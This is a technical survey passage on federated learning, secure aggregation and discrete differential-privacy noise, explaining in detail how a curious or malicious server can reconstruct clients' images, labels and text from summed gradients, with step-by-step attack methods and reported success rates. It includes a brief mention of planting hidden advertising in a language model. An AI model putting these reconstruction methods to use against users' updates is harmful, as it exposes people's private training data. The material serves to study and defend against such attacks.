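# Discrete bounded noise under secure aggregation as a defence against gradient inversion

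## Federated learning, secure aggregation and differential privacy

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stay with their owners, on phones or inside institutions such as hospitals. Each participant, or client, computes from its own data how the model should change and sends only that change, a long vector of numbers called an update, to a central server. Updates can still reveal the data behind them. In a gradient inversion attack, an attacker reconstructs training examples from a gradient or a sum of gradients.

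Designers of federated learning systems often combine two defences, secure aggregation and differential privacy. Secure aggregation is a cryptographic protocol under which the server can see only the sum of the clients' updates. Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can affect what the server sees, and designers usually achieve it by adding random noise. The noise has to be discrete because secure aggregation works on integers. Some designs also limit each noise value to a fixed maximum size. Whether such noise prevents an attacker from recovering data from the sum depends on the amount of noise, the shape of its distribution and how the server behaves.

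### One round of training

A round begins when the server picks some clients at random and sends them the current model, a vector of weights $w_t$. In the version that *DISAGG* (Mehmood, Tatsis and colleagues, 2026) describes, each client then takes several steps of stochastic gradient descent. In each step, it computes the gradient of the model's error on a small batch of its examples and moves the weights slightly against that gradient. It then subtracts the weights it received from its final weights and returns the difference, $x_i$. The server adds the differences to the old model, $w_{t+1} = w_t + \sum_i x_i$, and starts the next round.

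In another variant, the client returns a gradient and the server takes the step. Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2016) use this variant in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data*, weighting each gradient by the client's number of examples, and suggest 10,000 clients per round out of ten million as a realistic scale. In both variants, the server needs only sums across clients.

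Their running example is a phone keyboard that predicts the next word. In common network designs, each vocabulary word has at least one weight whose gradient is non-zero only if the user typed that word. Anyone who reads a single user's update can therefore list the words that user typed recently. Someone who sees only the sum of many users' updates can tell that at least one of them typed a given word, but not which user did.

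### Pairwise masks

The standard protocol comes from Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2017), in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning*. Every pair of clients $u < v$ agrees on a secret random number $s_{u,v}$ between 0 and $m-1$, where $m$ is the modulus. The first client of the pair adds the number to its update and the second subtracts it, so client $u$ uploads

$$y_u = x_u + \sum_{v > u} s_{u,v} - \sum_{v < u} s_{v,u} \pmod m .$$

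*LightSecAgg* (2021), which proposes a faster protocol, illustrates this older one with three clients, enough to show how it works. In the example here, $m = 100$ and clients 1, 2 and 3 hold 5, 12 and 8. Clients 1 and 2 agree on the mask 37, clients 1 and 3 on 81, and clients 2 and 3 on 64.

| Client | Update | Masks | Upload modulo 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | + 37 + 81 | 23 |
| 2 | 12 | − 37 + 64 | 39 |
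| 3 | 8 | − 81 − 64 | 63 |

The server adds 23, 39 and 63, gets 125, and reduces it modulo 100 to 25, which is 5 + 12 + 8. The masks cancel because each is added once and subtracted once. The three uploads fit other inputs equally well. For example, the clients would have sent the same numbers if they had held 20, 1 and 4 and drawn the masks 0, 3 and 38. For every triple of inputs that adds up to 25 modulo 100, there are exactly 100 such sets of masks, all equally likely, so the uploads give no evidence for one triple over another. Bonawitz and colleagues state the general lemma that the masked values look uniformly random apart from having the right sum.

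Clients mask every coordinate of an update. To avoid exchanging whole vectors of masks, each pair of clients agrees on a short seed and expands it with a pseudorandom generator. The modulus must exceed the largest possible sum. If the three clients above held 50, 40 and 30, with a modulus of 100, the server would read 20 instead of 120, an error called wraparound. Under Bonawitz and colleagues' rule for avoiding wraparound, 1,024 clients with 16-bit inputs need 26 bits per coordinate.

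If a phone loses its connection before uploading, the masks it shares with other clients stay in the total. For example, if client 3 drops out after the others have uploaded, the server gets 23 + 39 = 62, while the true sum of the remaining two is 17. The 2017 protocol handles this with secret sharing. Each client splits the key that generates its masks into pieces, one for every other client, such that any $t$ pieces rebuild the key and fewer reveal nothing about it. The remaining clients send the server their pieces of the missing client's key, and the server rebuilds the key and removes the leftover masks.

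This repair is unsafe if the client was only slow, because the server can read an update that arrives after it has rebuilt that client's masks. Each client therefore adds a second, private mask, which it also splits into pieces. The other clients release pieces of either a given client's pairwise key or its private mask, never both.

Dropouts still slow the server down. In the prototype, with 1,000 clients and 100,000 coordinates, the server needed about five seconds when every client stayed and almost seven minutes when 30% left. Much later work, including *DISAGG*, aims to reduce such overhead without changing what the server learns.

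Secure aggregation does not protect the sum of the clients' updates, which the server learns. Bonawitz and colleagues prove security by simulation: a program that knows only the sum of the honest clients' updates could generate messages that no efficient observer could tell from the ones the server really sees. The messages therefore reveal nothing beyond the sum, but the proof does not limit what someone can infer from the sum itself. If every client but one sends zeros, for example, the sum is the remaining client's exact update, even though the protocol has worked as designed. In *The Distributed Discrete Gaussian Mechanism for Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation*, Kairouz, Liu and Steinke (2021) use differential privacy to limit what the sum reveals.

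### Differential privacy

Let $M$ be a randomised procedure, such as "add up the updates and add noise", and let $D$ and $D'$ be two datasets that differ in one person's data. $M$ satisfies $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differential privacy if, for every such pair and every set $E$ of possible outputs,

$$P[M(D) \in E] \le e^{\varepsilon} \cdot P[M(D') \in E] + \delta .$$

An observer who sees the output can then draw only weak conclusions about whether the person took part. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0$, one person's data can make no outcome more than about 1.1 times as likely. With $\varepsilon = 1$ the factor is 2.7, and with $\varepsilon = 10$ it is about 22,000, which is hardly a limit. The term $\delta$ is added to the bound, so an outcome that could never occur without a person's data may occur with probability up to $\delta$ when the data are included. Pure differential privacy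 is the case $\delta = 0$. In *SoK*, a survey of designs that combine cryptography with differential privacy, Capano, Böhler and Weggenmann (2026) note that machine-learning work typically keeps $\delta$ far below one divided by the number of records.

"Differ in one person's data" can mean two things, and published values of $\varepsilon$ are comparable only if they use the same definition. Kairouz and colleagues define $D'$ as omitting the person entirely, while others replace the person's data with someone else's. A replacement is a removal followed by an addition, so a guarantee of $\varepsilon$ under the first definition becomes up to $2\varepsilon$ under the second.

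How much noise a quantity needs depends on its sensitivity, the most that one person's data can change it. The raw sum of updates has no finite sensitivity, because an unusual example can produce an arbitrarily large gradient. Clipping fixes this. The client chooses a limit $K$ and replaces its update $g$ by

$$g \cdot \min\left(1, \frac{K}{\lVert g \rVert_2}\right),$$

where $\lVert g \rVert_2$ is the ordinary Euclidean length. With $K = 1$, the vector (3, 4), of length 5, shrinks to (0.6, 0.8), while an update shorter than 1 stays as it is. Adding or removing one client now moves the sum by at most $K$.

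Choosing $K$ is a compromise, because a low limit distorts the updates and a high one requires more noise. When Capano and colleagues trained an image classifier with differential privacy on encrypted pooled data, accuracy was 82% at $K = 3$ and three percentage points lower at $K = 1$. At $K = 10$, the noise reduced accuracy to near chance.

Differential privacy is useful for training because of two properties, post-processing and composition. Under post-processing, anything computed from a differentially private output without going back to the data satisfies the same guarantee. The server can rescale the noisy sum, update the model with it or run a gradient inversion attack on it without increasing $\varepsilon$. Composition bounds the total privacy loss over many rounds. The simplest accounting adds the $\varepsilon$ values of successive rounds, so 100 rounds at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ could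 total as much as $\varepsilon = 10$. Finer accounting methods give considerably smaller totals.

### One record or one client

The "one person" in the definition can mean one training example or one client. Under record-level privacy, $D$ and $D'$ differ in a single training example, such as one photograph or one sentence. Under client-level privacy, which the literature usually calls user-level privacy, they differ in all of one client's data. A client must clip the gradient of each example for record-level privacy, and its whole update for client-level privacy.

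Record-level privacy may be the right aim for a hospital that holds one record for each of thousands of patients, but it can be far too weak for a phone, where a single user contributes thousands of words and phrases. A record-level guarantee extends to a group of $z$ records, but $\varepsilon$ grows to $z\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ grows even faster. If $\varepsilon = 0.1$ for one record, the guarantee for a user with 100 records is only $\varepsilon = 10$. Capano and colleagues found client-level guarantees in only 27% of the 22 designs they surveyed, so a small published $\varepsilon$ often covers much less than a client's data.

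### Noise on the integers

Differential privacy typically uses real-valued noise from a Laplace or Gaussian distribution. Secure aggregation adds integers modulo $m$, so the clients' noise must also be integer-valued. Real-valued noise also creates a privacy risk because computers can only approximate real numbers. *The Discrete Gaussian for Differential Privacy* (Canonne, Kamath and Steinke, 2020) describes Ilya Mironov's 2012 demonstration that the low-order bits of a noisy floating-point result often reveal the value before noise was added. Mironov could use such results to rebuild an entire dataset rapidly while the system recorded almost no privacy loss. Exact sampling from a distribution on the integers avoids this problem.

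The discrete Laplace distribution with scale $t$ gives each integer $x$ the probability

$$P[X = x] = C_t \, e^{-|x|/t}, \qquad C_t = \frac{1 - e^{-1/t}}{1 + e^{-1/t}} .$$

For $t = 1$, the probabilities are 46% for zero, 17% each for 1 and −1, and 6% each for 2 and −2. If the true value is an integer with sensitivity $\Delta$, setting $t = \Delta/\varepsilon$ gives pure $\varepsilon$-differential privacy, because one person shifts the centre of the distribution by at most $\Delta$. The exponent therefore changes by at most $\Delta/t = \varepsilon$ at every possible output, and no probability changes by more than a factor of $e^{\varepsilon}$.

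The discrete Gaussian with scale $\sigma$ has the probabilities

$$P[X = x] = \frac{1}{S_\sigma} \exp\left(-\frac{x^2}{2\sigma^2}\right), \qquad S_\sigma = \sum_{k=-\infty}^{\infty} \exp\left(-\frac{k^2}{2\sigma^2}\right) .$$

At $\sigma = 1$, the discrete Gaussian draws 0 with probability 40%, 1 and −1 with probability 24% each, and 2 and −2 with probability 5% each. Large values are much rarer than under the Laplace distribution, which is why the discrete Gaussian cannot provide pure differential privacy. For example, the output −10 is about 36,000 times as likely when the true value is 0 as when it is 1. This ratio keeps growing as outputs become more negative, so no finite $\varepsilon$ covers every output.

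Such outputs are extremely improbable, and $\delta$ accounts for them. The natural measure for this noise is concentrated differential privacy, a variant with a single parameter, here $\rho = \Delta^2/2\sigma^2$. This guarantee implies ordinary differential privacy with $\varepsilon = \rho + 2\sqrt{\rho \ln(1/\delta)}$ for any $\delta$.

Canonne and colleagues find that neither the Gaussian nor the Laplace distribution is better in every case. The Gaussian has half the variance of the Laplace for the same small $\rho$, but only the Laplace can be used if $\delta$ must be zero. For long vectors, Laplace noise scales with the sum of the absolute changes in all coordinates, while Gaussian noise scales with the Euclidean length of the change, which can be a thousand times smaller in a million dimensions. Neither distribution is bounded, because both give every integer a positive probability.

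Exact sampling still depends on good random bits. Gerolimetto Fabrello, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Analysis of Randomness Quality in Differential Privacy Mechanisms*, fed deliberately damaged bits into a discrete Laplace sampler and ran a million counting queries for each source. They could reliably detect departures from the expected distribution once they had tampered with roughly one bit in every 8 to 16. They caution that a detectable departure does not by itself mean that the privacy guarantee is broken.

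### Who adds the noise

In the central model, a trusted server collects the exact sum, adds noise once and publishes the result. This requires the least noise. It protects people from those who later see the trained model, but not from the server, which has already seen the exact sum.

The local model assumes no trusted party, so each client adds enough noise to protect its update even if the server reads it directly. If one update needs noise of variance $\sigma^2$, the sum over $n$ clients has noise of variance $n\sigma^2$, and with 10,000 clients the typical error is 100 times that in the central model. Capano and colleagues mention a telemetry system of this kind at Google that failed to detect a signal common to a million users despite billions of reports.

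The distributed model uses secure aggregation to get near the accuracy of the first with little of its trust. Each client adds a noise share of variance $\sigma^2/n$ and then masks the result. The shares add up to variance $\sigma^2$, and the server never sees a sum without noise. (The parties can also draw one joint noise value inside a secure computation, which is slower.)

Kairouz and colleagues consider ten thousand clients that each add discrete Gaussian noise with $\sigma = 1$, where one client can change the sum by at most 1. Their bound for the sum gives $\rho < 0.0002$, or an ordinary $\varepsilon$ below 0.1 at $\delta = 10^{-5}$. A single client's value, protected only by that client's own noise, would have $\varepsilon \approx 5.3$ at the same $\delta$. Nearly all of the protection therefore depends on the masks remaining secure and on the other clients adding their noise.

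### Two kinds of server

An honest-but-curious server follows the protocol but tries to learn what it can from the messages it receives. Most of the designs in the survey by Capano and colleagues assume honest-but-curious parties. A malicious server may also deviate from the protocol by sending false messages, altering the model or deciding who takes part.

Bonawitz and colleagues cover part of the malicious case. A malicious server can send clients conflicting lists of who has dropped out, to collect both kinds of key pieces for the same client. An extra round prevents this by having the clients sign the list of survivors and check each other's signatures. If the server works alone, a threshold $t$ of more than half the clients is enough for security and guarantees that the sum includes more than half of them. The threshold rises to two thirds if the server colludes with up to a third of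 the clients.

The proof against a malicious server also requires a trusted registry of the clients' public keys. Without one, the server can invent all the other participants (a sybil attack), collect every piece of one client's key and read that client's update. The registry lets clients check who signed a message, but it doesn't stop a malicious server from changing the model it sends out at the start of the round.

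## How training data can be recovered from a summed gradient

A gradient depends on the examples that produced it. In some layers of a neural network, the dependence is so simple that an attacker can recover an example exactly with a single division. Secure aggregation without noise makes recovery harder but does not always prevent it.

### The leak in a fully connected layer

In a fully connected layer, every neuron receives the whole input. Neuron $j$ computes $z_j = w_j \cdot x + b_j$, where $x$ is the input vector, $w_j$ is the neuron's weight vector and $b_j$ is its bias. With the common ReLU function, the neuron outputs $z_j$ if it is positive and zero otherwise. The neuron is active on an example if $z_j$ is positive.

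Let $\ell$ be the model's error on one example and $c_j$ the rate at which that error changes with $z_j$. A small increase in the neuron's $k$-th weight changes $z_j$ by $x_k$ times as much, while a small increase in the bias changes $z_j$ by the same amount. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi (2026), in *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning*, write the two gradients as

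$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial w_j} = c_j \, x, \qquad \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial b_j} = c_j .$$

A neuron's weight gradient is a multiple of the input $x$, and its bias gradient is that multiple. An attacker can therefore recover $x$ by dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient, without knowing the example's label or anything about the later layers. If the neuron is inactive, both gradients are zero and contain no information about $x$.

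If an image has three pixels with brightness (0.2, 0.9, 0.5) on a scale from 0 to 1, and $c_j = -0.4$, then the weight gradient is (−0.08, −0.36, −0.20) and the bias gradient is −0.4. Dividing each entry of the weight gradient by the bias gradient returns the original pixels.

The division fails when several examples activate the same neuron, because their gradients add up. Suppose a second image, (0.8, 0.1, 0.3), also activates the neuron, with $c_j = 0.1$. The summed weight gradient is then (0, −0.35, −0.17) and the summed bias gradient is −0.3. Their ratio is about (0, 1.17, 0.57), which is neither image, and its second pixel is brighter than white. In general the ratio is

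$$\frac{\sum_i c_{ij} \, x_i}{\sum_i c_{ij}},$$

where $i$ runs over the examples that activate neuron $j$. *No More Guessing* (2026), which presents another attack on fully connected layers, treats the separation of such mixtures as the central difficulty of this kind of attack.

### A sum over clients as one large batch

Suppose $N$ clients receive the same model, and each returns its average gradient over $B$ examples. The server sees

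$$\sum_{u=1}^{N} \frac{1}{B} \sum_{i \in D_u} \nabla \ell_i \;=\; N \cdot \frac{1}{NB} \sum_{\text{all } i} \nabla \ell_i ,$$

where $D_u$ is the batch of client $u$. The right-hand side is $N$ times the gradient that a single client would send if it held all $NB$ examples. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Scale-MIA*, call this combined set the global batch. A global batch of 512 can come from 512 phones with one example each, from 16 clients with 32 each, or from one client with 512.

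An attack that works on one client's batch of 128 should therefore work on a sum from 16 clients with eight examples each. This holds exactly only if every client computes one gradient on the same weights. If clients take several local steps, their weights move in different directions, and the server can only estimate the combined gradient. Clipping multiplies a client's weight and bias gradients by the same factor, so dividing one by the other still recovers the example at a neuron that only one example activates.

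Secure aggregation helps by mixing each client's examples with those of everyone else in the round and by removing the link between an example and its owner. An attacker who recovers a photograph from the sum cannot tell from the sum alone which client held it, a property that Shi and colleagues call "privacy by shuffling". This anonymity offers little protection if the example itself identifies someone, as a face or a signed message does.

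### Gradient matching

Gradient matching is a general way to attack a gradient, and it does not depend on a particular kind of layer. The attacker starts with random dummy inputs $x'$ and labels $y'$, computes the gradient they would produce, and compares it with the observed gradient $g$. The attacker then adjusts the dummy data to reduce the difference and repeats this many times, looking for

$$\arg\min_{x', y'} \; \lVert \nabla \ell(x', y') - g \rVert^2 .$$

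If the search succeeds, the dummy data resemble the real data. The server can run the search without altering the model or the protocol, so even an honest-but-curious server can carry out the attack.

The search becomes harder as the batch grows, because every pixel value in every image is an unknown. A batch of 64 images with 12,288 values each has 786,432 unknowns. *Cocktail Party Attack* (Kariyappa, Guo and colleagues, 2022) reports that the original 2019 method worked for batches of up to eight small colour photographs from the CIFAR-10 collection. A later version that favours smooth images reached batches of 100. For the larger ImageNet photographs, the limit was about 48, and reaching it required statistics that only some networks store.

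More recent versions have not removed the limit. Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ARES*, say that attacks by an honest-but-curious server usually work only on fewer than 64 examples. They tested four such attacks on five image collections, and none produced a recognisable image at a batch size of 256.

In *Gradient Disaggregation*, Lam, Wei and colleagues (2021) tested gradient matching on true sums over several clients, each holding one image. They measured how close the reconstructions were to the originals by the peak signal-to-noise ratio, where higher means closer. With one client the ratio was 36.5 decibels, or a typical pixel error of 1.5% of the brightness range. It fell to 18.8 decibels with two clients, 13.9 with four and 6.1 with 32. At 6.1 decibels the typical error is half the brightness range, so the image is lost. The mixing that secure aggregation provides can therefore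 defend against gradient matching.

### Separating mixed signals

Kariyappa and colleagues argue that this protection reflects a weakness of gradient matching rather than a property of the sum. Their cocktail party attack is named after the problem of picking out individual voices at a noisy party. If several microphones each record a different mixture of the same voices, a listener can separate the voices by comparing the recordings. In a fully connected layer, each neuron's weight gradient is likewise a different mixture of the same examples.

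If the rows of a matrix $X$ are the examples and the rows of $G$ are the weight gradients, then $G = AX$, where $A$ contains the unknown mixing factors. The attacker looks for a matrix $U$ that undoes the mixing, so that $UG$ is close to $X$. Independent component analysis, a standard signal-processing technique, chooses $U$ so that the distribution of values in $UG$ is far from bell-shaped, because mixtures of many signals tend towards a bell shape and real images do not. The method also penalises solutions that return the same image twice and, for images, favours smoothness.

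For a batch of 64, $U$ has 4,096 entries whatever the size of the images, which is why the attack's advantage over gradient matching is greatest for large images. Kariyappa and colleagues scored both attacks by a measure of perceived difference, where lower is better. On batches of 64 images from Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, their attack scored 0.22 and gradient matching scored 0.62. On batches of 256 smaller images from CIFAR-10, both scored about 0.61.

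Most image classifiers begin with convolutional layers, which process small patches of the image, and have fully connected layers only near the end. From those later layers, the attack recovers an embedding, the list of numbers the network uses to represent an image internally. A second step then searches for an image with that embedding. Kariyappa and colleagues used this two-step attack on ImageNet batches of up to 1,024 images with an honest-but-curious server.

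They tested the attack on single batches, not on sums of gradients from separate clients. The attack needs at least as many neurons in the attacked layer as there are examples. Such layers often have up to a few thousand neurons, so a round with 10,000 phones would exceed the limit even if each phone contributed only one example.

### Removing one example at a time

Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi instead repeat the simple division. In the example with two images, suppose another neuron is active only on the second image. The attacker recovers that image from the other neuron and calculates the image's contribution to the first neuron's gradients, which is (0.08, 0.01, 0.03) for the weights and 0.1 for the bias. Subtracting this contribution leaves (−0.08, −0.36, −0.20) for the weights and −0.4 for the bias. Dividing the remaining weight gradient by the remaining bias gradient gives the first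 image.

To calculate a recovered image's contribution, the server needs the image's label. It has a copy of the model, so it can run the image through with every possible label and compare the predicted bias gradients with the observed ones, which only the true label will match. The same test identifies false candidates, because no label produces a match for a mixture of several images. Subtracting a false image would introduce errors into every later step.

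The procedure has the same structure as decoding an erasure code, which encodes data so that the receiver can recover what is lost in transmission. In the code that Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi build on, each packet combines a random selection of message blocks. The receiver finds a packet with only one block and removes that block from all the other packets, which leaves more packets with only one block. Here, the neurons correspond to the packets and the training examples to the blocks.

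Repeated subtraction also overcomes a geometric limit on earlier attacks. A neuron is active for inputs on one side of a flat boundary. An example can be alone on that side only if it lies at an outer corner of the batch, so an attack that recovers only isolated examples cannot recover the inner ones. Once the attacker has removed the outer examples, inner ones become corners.

The following table gives the average share of a batch that the attack recovered exactly. MNIST is a collection of handwritten digits. For the last row, the server altered the model's biases using a separate batch of similar images.

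| Images | Server | 64 | 128 | 256 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Honest-but-curious | 99.7% | 94.7% | 17.5% | 0.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Honest-but-curious | 99.4% | 66.6% | 21.5% | 2.7% |
| MNIST | Honest-but-curious | 48.4% | 1.7% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Malicious | 100% | 100% | 99.9% | 46.9% |

An honest-but-curious server can recover small ImageNet batches almost completely, but recovery drops sharply between batch sizes of 128 and 256. A sum over ten hospitals with ten images each would fall below that range, while a sum over thousands of phones would be far above it. Recovery also depends strongly on the data. At a batch size where most of the ImageNet images were exposed, almost all of the digits stayed hidden.

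The attacker is more likely to recover unusual examples. In one run on an unaltered network with 256 images, successive passes recovered and removed 17, 18, 13, 10 and 3 images, 61 in total, before stalling. The first were the least typical, often darker than the rest. Some neurons are active on almost every image and others only on unusual ones, so an unusual image is more likely to be the only one that activates some neuron. Mixing therefore gives people with unusual data the least protection against this attack.

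A malicious server can extend the chain of subtractions by changing the biases, which determine how many examples activate each neuron. In a suitable pattern from coding theory, about half the neurons respond to two examples, a sixth to three, and a few to only one. With altered biases, Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi recovered more than 90% of the examples in batches of several hundred on many of their datasets. On ImageNet, they recovered 98% of 300 images even without any data of their own to guide the changes.

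All these tests simulated one client's batch. They used a two-layer network with 1,000 neurons, and for the honest-but-curious server the weights were random, as they are in the first round of training. The attack requires a fully connected first layer, which rules out most modern image classifiers. The experiments used 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, whereas secure aggregation works on integers, so rounding would leave small errors after each subtraction. A sum of clients' gradients equals the gradient of one large batch, which suggests that the attack carries over to several clients, but the reported success rates come from conditions more favourable to the attacker.

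### A malicious server and a true sum

Shi and colleagues tested their attack, Scale-MIA, on sums across separate clients, with eight clients by default. The server changes the model's weights but not its architecture. It makes every neuron in a fully connected layer deep inside the network compute the same quantity, the average value of the embedding. Only the biases differ, so each neuron becomes active above a different threshold.

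Suppose one neuron is active above 0.4 and the next above 0.5. Subtracting the second neuron's gradient from the first's leaves only the contribution of examples whose average lies between 0.4 and 0.5. If there is exactly one such example, dividing the remaining weight gradient by the remaining bias gradient gives its embedding. A decoder that the server trained beforehand on similar images turns the embedding back into a picture. If two examples fall into the same interval, the attacker gets a blurred mixture of them.

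The server sets the thresholds so that each interval is equally likely to contain an example. Collisions become more frequent as the global batch grows, and Shi and colleagues found that the attack works well when the batch has up to about half as many examples as there are neurons. On CIFAR-10, with 1,024 neurons, they recovered 93% of a global batch of 64, 85% of 256 and 48% of 1,024. They counted an image as recovered above 18 decibels, which allows a typical pixel error of up to 13%, so a recovered image is recognisable but may not be an exact copy.

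With a fixed global batch of 300, the attack's recovery rate changed only slightly as the number of clients varied from 5 to 30. Training locally for five steps instead of one also made little difference, lowering the recovery rate for 64 images from 93% to 91%. The number of examples in the sum protects the clients, and additional clients help because they add examples.

For this attack, the server needs suitable images to train its decoder. A few hundred are enough if they resemble the clients' data. When Shi and colleagues trained the decoder on butterflies, the recovery rate for a batch of 256 was 79% on a different species of butterfly and 47% on frogs. Gong and colleagues need no such images, because their method relies on the fact that most natural images compress well. With ten clients and global batches of 320 and 640, they reached average ratios of 53.7 and 51.9 decibels, although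 the server had to send each client a different model.

The weight these results deserve depends partly on whether clients would notice the changes. *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) leaves malicious servers out of its tests, partly on the ground that clients can detect manipulation in the model or the gradients. Shi and colleagues consider their attack, Scale-MIA, hard to detect because the architecture stays the same, and the final accuracy of their model was about 73% with or without it. However, the attack sets all the weights of one layer to the same value, which clients could detect, but only if they inspect the weights they receive.

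### Comparing sums from many rounds

Secure aggregation protects each round separately, but the server receives sums from many rounds with different participants. Suppose three clients hold the values 5, 12 and 8 and take part in pairs. The server receives 17 from clients 1 and 2, 20 from clients 2 and 3, and 13 from clients 1 and 3. It can calculate client 1's value as (17 + 13 − 20)/2 = 5, even though each sum combined two clients' values.

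Lam and colleagues extend this to whole updates and thousands of clients. If each client sends the same update whenever it takes part, the sums satisfy

$$G_{\text{sums}} = P \, G_{\text{clients}},$$

where $P$ has one row per round and one column per client, with a 1 where the client took part and a 0 elsewhere. A server that knows $P$ can find the individual updates by ordinary linear regression. Lam and colleagues assume that the server does not know $P$ but does know how often each device took part in, for example, every ten rounds. Operators collect such counts to make sure that training does not drain users' batteries. The counts narrow the search enough for an optimisation program to reconstruct $P$ column by column.

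In simulations with random vectors in place of real updates, the method reconstructed $P$ exactly for up to 1,024 clients, given enough rounds. Lam and colleagues also tested it on updates from a small image classifier, with 100 clients, a tenth of whom took part in each of 200 rounds. They recovered $P$ completely in most settings, although each client's updates varied from round to round. In the worst case, where clients drew a different 90% of their data each time and trained only briefly, the method recovered 6% of the columns.

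Once the clients' updates have been separated, the attacker can apply gradient matching to each one. For clients that trained for several local passes, matching gave 13.3 decibels on a sum over ten clients and 18.6 decibels on individual updates that Lam and colleagues had first separated from sums over a group of 100 clients. Separation also lets the attacker link recovered data to the client that owns it, which a single sum hides.

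The main experiments assume that the server keeps the model fixed across rounds, so that a client's updates stay similar. This departs from honest training, but less conspicuously than rewriting the weights. Wang, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking Secure Aggregation*, consider the need for participation data impractical. Lam and colleagues had already argued that Google's published system design includes such data.

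### Labels and text

Even when the server cannot recover the inputs, it may learn how many examples belong to each class. A classifier's last layer has one neuron per class, and standard training turns the neurons' outputs into probabilities. For a single example, the bias gradient of class $k$ is the predicted probability $p_k$, minus 1 if $k$ is the true class. If a model predicts 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 and the first class is correct, the gradients are −0.8, 0.5 and 0.3, and the only negative entry identifies the label.

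In a sum over many examples, the entry for class $k$ is the total of the predicted probabilities for that class minus the number of examples in it. Suppose an untrained model gives each of ten classes a probability of 0.1, and the round contains 100 examples. The probabilities for each class add up to 10, so an entry of −7 means that 17 examples belong to that class. The server learns how many examples of each class are in the round, but not which clients contributed them.

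Wang and colleagues recovered each client's labels from true sums with 100% accuracy. In their attack, a malicious server altered one layer and sent every client a different version of the model.

Summed gradients can also reveal information about text. In *When the Aggregator Cheats*, Zhu, Dai and colleagues (2026) reconstructed training material from only the aggregated gradients of an eight-billion-parameter language model. The reconstructions were good enough for them to plant hidden advertising in the model, although they measured the success of the advertising rather than how closely the text matched the originals.

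### How leakage falls as clients join

Successful attacks show that a sum can leak, but a failed attack does not show that it is safe. Elkordy, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *How Much Privacy Does Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation Guarantee?*, look for an upper limit that holds for every attack by an honest-but-curious server. They use mutual information, which measures in bits how much one quantity reveals about another on average. For one round in which $N$ clients each compute a gradient on $B$ examples, one form of their bound on what the sum reveals about a client's update is

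$$I \;\le\; \frac{C \, d^*}{(N-1)B} + \frac{d^*}{2} \log \frac{N}{N-1} .$$

Here $C$ is a constant that depends on the distribution of the gradients, and $d^*$ is the number of independent directions in which the gradients vary. For large $N$, both terms shrink about in proportion to $1/N$, so doubling the number of clients roughly halves the bound. The bound grows in proportion to the number of rounds. Clients who share their updates with the server do not count towards $N$, because the server can subtract those updates from the sum.

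For a large model, the bound can still permit considerable leakage. If the gradients vary in 100,000 independent directions and 20 clients take part, the second term alone is about 3,700 bits. Elkordy and colleagues estimate the information in one CIFAR-10 image at 1,403 bits, so this term would allow more than two images' worth of information to leak.

They also estimated the leakage directly by training a small neural network to find dependence between one client's update and the sum. With more than 20 clients and 32 examples per client, the estimate fell below 5% of the information in a client's batch for CIFAR-10 and below 2% for MNIST. Larger batches reduced the estimate, which for CIFAR-10 fell from about 12% with 16 examples per client to less than 1% with 256. This kind of estimator approximates a lower bound on mutual information, so the true leakage may be higher.

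The theorem assumes that all clients draw their data independently from the same distribution, which is not true of hospitals with different patients or phones with different users. It also assumes that the gradients, after a suitable change of coordinates, have independent components or follow a similarly regular distribution. Elkordy and colleagues acknowledge that the models of training used to support the independence assumption exclude networks with ReLU. The exact recovery attacks exploit ReLU because it switches neurons off for most examples, leaving some neurons active for only one. The theorem therefore does not contradict those attacks or protect against them.

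One person can also suffer a serious loss of privacy even when the average leakage is small. Five per cent of the information in 32 CIFAR-10 images is about 2,200 bits, more than one whole image contains. The same percentage could mean that a faint trace of every image leaked, or one image in full.

Elkordy and colleagues suggest treating the other clients' updates as noise, so that designers need to add only enough random noise to reach the desired level of privacy. But other clients' updates hide a person's contribution only where they affect the same weights. In the phone keyboard example, if only one person in the round typed a rare word, the sum for that word's own weights contains only that person's contribution, whether the round has 20 clients or 10,000.

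## How clients turn their updates into noisy integers

The distributed discrete Gaussian mechanism of Kairouz and colleagues turns each client's real-valued update into noisy integers that secure aggregation can add. Later systems build on it. *Distributed and Private Textual Data Synthesis from Embeddings* (2026), for example, uses the client's steps almost unchanged.

### From a real vector to integers

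Each of $n$ clients holds an update $x_i$ with $d$ coordinates. Everyone agrees beforehand on a clipping limit $c$, a grid spacing $\gamma$ called the granularity, a noise scale $\sigma$, the modulus $m$ and a list of $d$ random signs.

The client first clips its update to length $c$, and no later step corrects the distortion this causes. It then divides every coordinate by $\gamma$, so with $\gamma = 0.1$ the value 0.42 becomes 4.2. The division adds no error, but $\gamma$ determines how coarse the later rounding is and how soon the sum overflows.

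Next, the client spreads the vector's length evenly over its coordinates. An update can have most of its length in a few coordinates, and these would wrap around unless the modulus were very large. The client flips signs according to the shared random list, then multiplies the vector by a Walsh–Hadamard matrix, whose entries are all $1/\sqrt{d}$ or $-1/\sqrt{d}$. In four dimensions, this turns (8, 0, 0, 0) into four coordinates of size 4. Without the random signs, the same matrix would turn (4, 4, 4, 4) into (8, 0, 0, 0). The signs make such a concentration unlikely for any particular update.

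This rotation preserves lengths and the server can undo it exactly, so it adds no error. The signs can be public because the privacy proof does not depend on them. Multiplication takes only about $d \log d$ operations, but $d$ must be a power of two, so clients pad their vectors with zeros. A model with 5,000,500 weights grows to 8,388,608 coordinates. Kairouz and colleagues point out that a Fourier transform would need at most one extra zero.

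The client then rounds each coordinate at random to one of the two nearest integers. It rounds 42.3 up to 43 with probability 30% and down to 42 with probability 70%, so the result is correct on average and the errors of many clients partly cancel. In the original units, one client's rounding adds a variance of at most $\gamma^2/4$ per coordinate.

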